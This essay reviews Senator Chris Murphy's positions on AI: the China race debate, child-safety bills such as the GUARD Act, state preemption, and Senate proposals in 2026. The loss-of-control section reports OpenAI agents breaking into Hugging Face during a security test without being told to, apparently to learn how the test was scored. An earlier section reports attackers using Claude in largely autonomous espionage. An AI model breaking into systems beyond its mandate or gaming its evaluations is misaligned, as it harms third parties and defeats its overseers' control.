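Murphy begins the essay's attack on the industry by using the word "fraud" for the claim that America will lose to China if it regulates AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the case for that claim rests on assumptions that became popular in Washington: AGI is close, it will arrive suddenly, and whoever builds it first will gain lasting dominance. If all of these are true, a delay of a few months could be decisive, so even a sensible-looking rule that causes one is dangerous. Vance made a more ordinary economic argument in Paris, where he said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to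 R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. The fear of losing to China also extends to Democrats. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told an Axios event in March 2026 that a moratorium would simply let China move quicker.

Murphy answers that China also regulates AI, having built some of the world's earliest AI rules between 2021 and 2023, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek still produced a cutting-edge model. This shows that a country can regulate AI and still produce strong models, but DeepSeek might have moved faster without the rules. Murphy said in Paris that China's rules were lighter than the European Union's. They also restrict political speech, which is almost certainly not the kind of regulation he wants.

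His other answer is stronger and doesn't depend on China being careful. "I want to beat China in the race for advanced AI. I do", he wrote. "But not at any cost." He argues that reaching AGI first is no victory if the technology, left unregulated, wrecks the American economy. This is persuasive only if the damage would be as bad as he says, so his case on China depends heavily on his forecast for jobs.

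Murphy would have done better to call the China argument an exaggeration than a "fraud". The companies clearly find it useful. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark told NonZero that their easiest way to avoid regulation is to say "But China!", after which regulators back off. But many people with nothing to sell believe the argument. Transformer cites a January 2025 Axios report in which officials under President Biden described their every move on AI as calculated to keep China from winning. Alvin Graylin's more measured view, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, is that the competition is real but the story of a single finishing line and a permanent winner is incomplete.

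### "Played"

Murphy's best-known exchange since 2023 began on 13 November 2025, when Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign that used its AI model, Claude. The company thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely responsible. The campaign targeted large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic called it "the first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention" and warned that less skilled groups would soon be able to do the same.

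Murphy wrote "Guys wake the f up" that day in a post quoted by Common Dreams. He warned that "this is going to destroy us—sooner than we think" unless the country made AI regulation "a national priority tomorrow".

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", in which an industry or firm shapes the rules to serve its own interests, for example by shutting out competitors. LeCun said Anthropic was frightening people with "dubious studies so that open source models are regulated out of existence". He meant models that anyone can download and run, which Meta published and Anthropic did not. The Stack reported the exchange and wrote that Murphy "has previous", or a track record, when it comes to AI hype.

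LeCun doubted the report and made an accusation about motive. Many security specialists shared his doubt. One consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value" because it gave other companies none of the technical details they would need to check it or look for the intruders themselves. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. The consultant's criticism is still fair, but Tentler's looks weak after what AI agents did the following summer. The report's basic claim was plausible even at the time, since OpenAI and the security firm Volexity had already reported suspected China-linked groups using AI.

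LeCun had already made much the same accusation about the motives of Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in October 2023, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that Sacks had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". But motive is little help in judging the dispute, because LeCun worked for a rival with a stake in open models, and Murphy had told Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, that taking AI's threat to jobs seriously would be "good politics" for whichever party did it.

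A better question is how the rules would affect competitors. Murphy named no particular rule in his post, but in Munich three months later he seemed to answer LeCun. He said that requiring watermarks on AI-generated content and keeping children away from chatbots "doesn't give advantage to one company or another". That is plausible for the rule about children. Watermarks are less neutral than he suggests, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can mark everything the model produces, while people who download an open model can often remove the marking.

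The suspicion of the closed labs has since gained some support. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were on the same side of a fight over open models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that both stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of those models. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that tighter restrictions would cement the two firms' lead, according to a news report quoted by Techdirt. Amodei's argument for caution is still serious, because once a developer has released a model for download, it can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards. LeCun's reply to Murphy did not allow for the possibility that a rule could benefit Anthropic and still be right.

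### Loss of control

Murphy has said much less about AI escaping human control than about jobs and friendship. He comes closest in the June essay, where he writes that every executive he met admitted having built "a machine that they could not understand or control". That is his paraphrase of private conversations. The claim about understanding is easier to accept than the one about control, since developers openly say that they can't fully explain how their models reach an answer. In Munich he worried instead that a few people would have too much control, and that one of them could "wake up one day", change a model's code and upend everyone else's lives. The "destroy us" post was also about people, in that case hackers using an AI tool.

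The essay's phrase better fits an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, whereas in Anthropic's 2025 report humans had chosen the targets. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

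The break-in also gave Murphy's opponents an example of an American restriction leading an American company to use a Chinese product. Platformer reported that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself because the Trump administration had made the companies limit their models' security skills before release. Hugging Face had to use Chinese models instead. However, Murphy had accused the same administration of refusing to regulate.

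Other senators led the response. Richard Blumenthal, Connecticut's senior senator, demanded an explanation from Altman in September, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue agents at the end of that month, but Altman declined to attend. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) quotes Hawley as saying at the hearing, "If you break it, you pay for it". The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

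In a post and video on 25 August that year, Murphy accused AI companies of a "massive campaign to destroy human creativity". He said they were buying millions of books, some of them among the last surviving copies, then scanning them and throwing them away. Benzinga's *Chris Murphy Accuses AI Companies of Buying Rare Books* (2026) reports that court filings document an Anthropic project that bought millions of books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and disposed of them. The claim that some were among the last surviving copies is Murphy's allegation and, as in 2023, he made something real sound more dramatic.

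In the same video, Murphy asked the companies to go "a little bit slower and a little bit more responsibly". Nine days later, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, went much further. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that he wanted a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Sanders later called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate floor speech, which Giella covered in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). It is unclear whether Murphy supports a halt, which would be hard to reconcile with his statement in the June essay that he wants America to win the race for advanced AI.

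## What Murphy has done in Congress

Murphy's work on AI in Congress covers much less than his speeches do. The bills he has backed would mostly keep children away from chatbots and social media, or stop the federal government from blocking state AI laws. Other senators led the main bills, and none had become law by the end of September 2026. He doesn't appear to have introduced any bill of his own on the most advanced models or on the job losses he predicts.

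Part of the explanation is that Democrats were in the minority and Murphy isn't on the Commerce or Judiciary committees, which handle most AI bills. But he does sit on the committee that covers labour and education. At its hearing he raised the idea of having experts approve AI tools for teachers, but didn't name a bill that would require it.

### Social media

In April 2023, a month after the ChatGPT tweet, Murphy joined Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, and two Republicans in introducing the Protecting Kids on Social Media Act. The bill, Murphy's first in this area, would have barred children under 13 from social media, required a parent's consent for teenagers' accounts, and stopped platforms from using algorithms to recommend posts to anyone under 18. It died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

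Schatz then led a milder successor, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Off Social Media Act* (2025), with Murphy among the original cosponsors. The bill keeps the ban on accounts for children under 13 but drops the parental consent requirement. It would bar platforms from using personalised recommendation systems on anyone under 17 and require schools to limit social media. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, would enforce the platform rules as it does its own rules on unfair practices, which carry fines.

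These duties depend on what a platform knows about a user's age. It would have to close the accounts of children it knows are under 13 and delete their data, but according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, it would not have to introduce broad age checks. Adults would therefore not have to show identification, but a ten-year-old who lies convincingly about their age may keep the account.

The Commerce Committee sent the bill to the full Senate without changes in June 2025. A House version followed in February 2026, according to *Congress Introduces Landmark Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children Online* (2026), from Rep. Anna Paulina Luna's office. Modern Action's tracking page, *Kids Off Social Media Act*, still lists the Senate bill as awaiting floor consideration.

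### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a bill on AI companions, is the most important AI legislation with Murphy's name on it. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it on 28 October 2025, and the U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2025) lists Murphy as one of five original cosponsors. Hawley's office reported in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025) that Murphy also appeared at the launch with parents whose children had killed or harmed themselves.

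The bill's first version would have required users of almost any AI chatbot to have an account and prove their age, and required the chatbot to remind them every 30 minutes that it wasn't human. The Judiciary Committee replaced it with a narrower version, published in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026). The new text requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions, but raises the maximum penalty from $100,000 to $250,000.

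Under the new text, a chatbot counts as a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user in either of two ways. One is to persistently suggest affection for the user or take part in exchanges where the user discloses emotions. The other is to keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. A chatbot that can discuss only one narrow subject is exempt.

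Suppose a 15-year-old talks every evening to an app that plays the same affectionate character. When the act took effect, 180 days after becoming law, the company would have to freeze the account until the user proved they were an adult. The company could check an identity document, or rely on age information that traces back to such a document and comes from a bank, an app store or the phone's operating system. It could also use another commercially reasonable method, but typing in a birth date would not be enough. The company also could not assume that the user is an adult because a parent uses the same phone or home network.

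If the age check showed that a user was 15, the bill would require the company to block the teenager from every companion it offers to the public, even if a parent approved. The company could still offer the teenager an ordinary chatbot without an age check. That chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and it could not claim to be a therapist or any other licensed professional.

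If the company let the teenager carry on, the US Attorney General could sue for up to $250,000 per violation. The text is unclear on whether each teenager would count as a separate violation, but if so, the maximum for a thousand teenagers would be $250 million. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop the company but could not collect fines under the act. A company with a reasonable age check would probably not be liable for a teenager who fooled it with an older sibling's identity card, because the ban applies when the check "determines that an individual is a minor". The company would still have to repeat the checks periodically.

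The bill would also create crimes that apply to all chatbots. A company would face a fine of up to $250,000 per offence if it knowingly or recklessly offered the public a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide, self-harm or violence.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Blake Moore, a Republican, introduced a House version the same day, Foushee's office reported in *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). By May the Senate bill had 19 cosponsors from both parties. The last action listed in Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on 11 May, which makes a floor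 vote possible but doesn't schedule one.

### Age checks, speech and useful tools

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, called the original bill a "surveillance and censorship regime" that would affect people of all ages. The group acknowledges that the narrower version addresses some of its broadest concerns, but still sees serious problems for privacy, online speech and parental choice.

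The privacy objection is hard to avoid, because a company can't identify children without checking adults too. To limit the damage, the bill would let companies collect only the data they need to verify age, and would require them to encrypt it in transit and delete it when they no longer need it. They could not sell or share it. These rules are sensible, but hackers could still steal the data before a company deletes it. Some adults also won't want their identity linked to an app where they discuss their loneliness.

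The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the bill would deprive minors of companions that can serve as therapists, tutors or coaches, and that it cuts parents out. The complaint about parents is accurate, but the one about tutors is only partly right. The bill exempts a program that can discuss only algebra, and a general chatbot that explains algebra without simulating a relationship isn't a companion. A tutor that plays a friendly wizard and remembers how the child's week went might well count as a companion.

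General chatbots are the bigger uncertainty. If a teenager tells one about a breakup and it responds sympathetically, a court would have to decide whether that "simulates" an emotional interaction. Until then, a cautious company might check every user's age, which would bring back much of what the committee took out, or make its chatbot colder towards people in distress.

Hawley has called the bill's approach "very modest" and said he and the cosponsors "could've gone a lot broader", according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. He also says it doesn't ban children from chatbots, which is true of the narrowed text. His main argument is that AI companions harm children. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that he told the committee the bill responds to a rise in cases of companions grooming children and driving them to suicide.

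The sponsors clearly considered legal challenges too. The bill's findings call protecting children from companions "a compelling governmental interest", a phrase from the test that American judges apply to many restrictions on speech. The test also requires such a law to be narrowly drawn, so the committee's changes probably improved the bill's chances in court. The committee also added a clause that would keep the rest of the act in force if a court struck down one part.

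### State laws

Murphy's clearest position on AI legislation is his opposition to preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. On 1 July 2025 he was one of 99 senators who voted to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted against removal. The House had passed a ten-year version of the moratorium.

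The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had championed the moratorium and voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Months later, in December 2025, Trump revived the idea by signing an executive order against state AI regulation. A president can't cancel a state's law by executive order, but states that passed AI regulations risked losing federal funds under the order.

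Murphy joined Schatz in introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the order. He said in his office's announcement, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, that states had to be able to protect families from a technology that could "destroy millions of jobs" and "addict kids to harmful chatbots". All the sponsors his office named in both chambers are Democrats. To become law, the bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto, so it is mainly a statement of position.

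A federal law that sets real rules and overrides the states is harder for Murphy to oppose than a moratorium that leaves AI unregulated. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to strip the moratorium in 2025, then drafted a bill of nearly 300 pages that, according to MeriTalk, would preempt state laws while protecting children, creators, conservatives and communities. Schatz argued for the GUARDRAILS Act on the grounds that states shouldn't be penalised for acting "in the meantime", which leaves room for a federal law later. In his own statement, Murphy doesn't address whether he would accept federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. The GUARD Act avoids the problem by leaving in place any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as it does.

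By June 2026 preemption was also holding up child safety legislation. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the House and Senate remained far apart, that advocacy groups disliked overriding state laws, and that White House factions disagreed about how far any deal should go.

### Campaign money and precedents

Murphy blames the industry's political spending for much of the deadlock. According to his office, he said at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 that AI and technology companies were spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on American politics to kill interest in regulation. He argued that the spending made it very difficult for any president to make AI a priority in talks with China or American allies.

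The scale is believable, since Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. But money can't be the whole explanation, because the GUARD Act passed committee with no votes against it.

In Munich he also said there was "plenty of history" of the United States regulating new industries to protect people. He went further at the education hearing, saying that "most complicated technologies" go through an approval process before they reach the public. New medicines and airliners do, but most software does not, and carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The bills described so far resemble an age limit on alcohol more than the testing of a drug, since none would make AI companies seek approval before releasing a product.

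### The proposals of autumn 2026

Something closer to drug approval emerged from other senators in September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that a bipartisan safety bill might appear within a week. This was probably the bill Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota.

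Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

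Murphy was not one of the three negotiators and doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the draft. It would be awkward for him because it combines a power much like the approval process he describes with the preemption of state law he has fought. A bill that overrode only state rules on catastrophic risk would leave state protections for children in place, while a broader one could remove many of the safeguards he wants states to keep.

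On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, as Sanders had called for earlier that month. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Murphy is not known to have endorsed or opposed the bill.

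The next day, Schatz, Britt, Chris Coons and James Lankford made a more modest proposal, that the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Murphy often works with these senators, and each had sponsored the GUARD Act or the Kids Off Social Media Act with him. He was already pushing for transparency in 2023, so it is a little surprising that he did not join them, though he could have signed on later.

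In July, Mark Warner, another GUARD Act cosponsor, released a package of AI bills covering infrastructure, workers and national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). Murphy has published nothing comparable, though his forecast for jobs is among the bleakest in the Senate.

Few of these proposals were likely to pass quickly. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported on 28 September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the GUARD Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.
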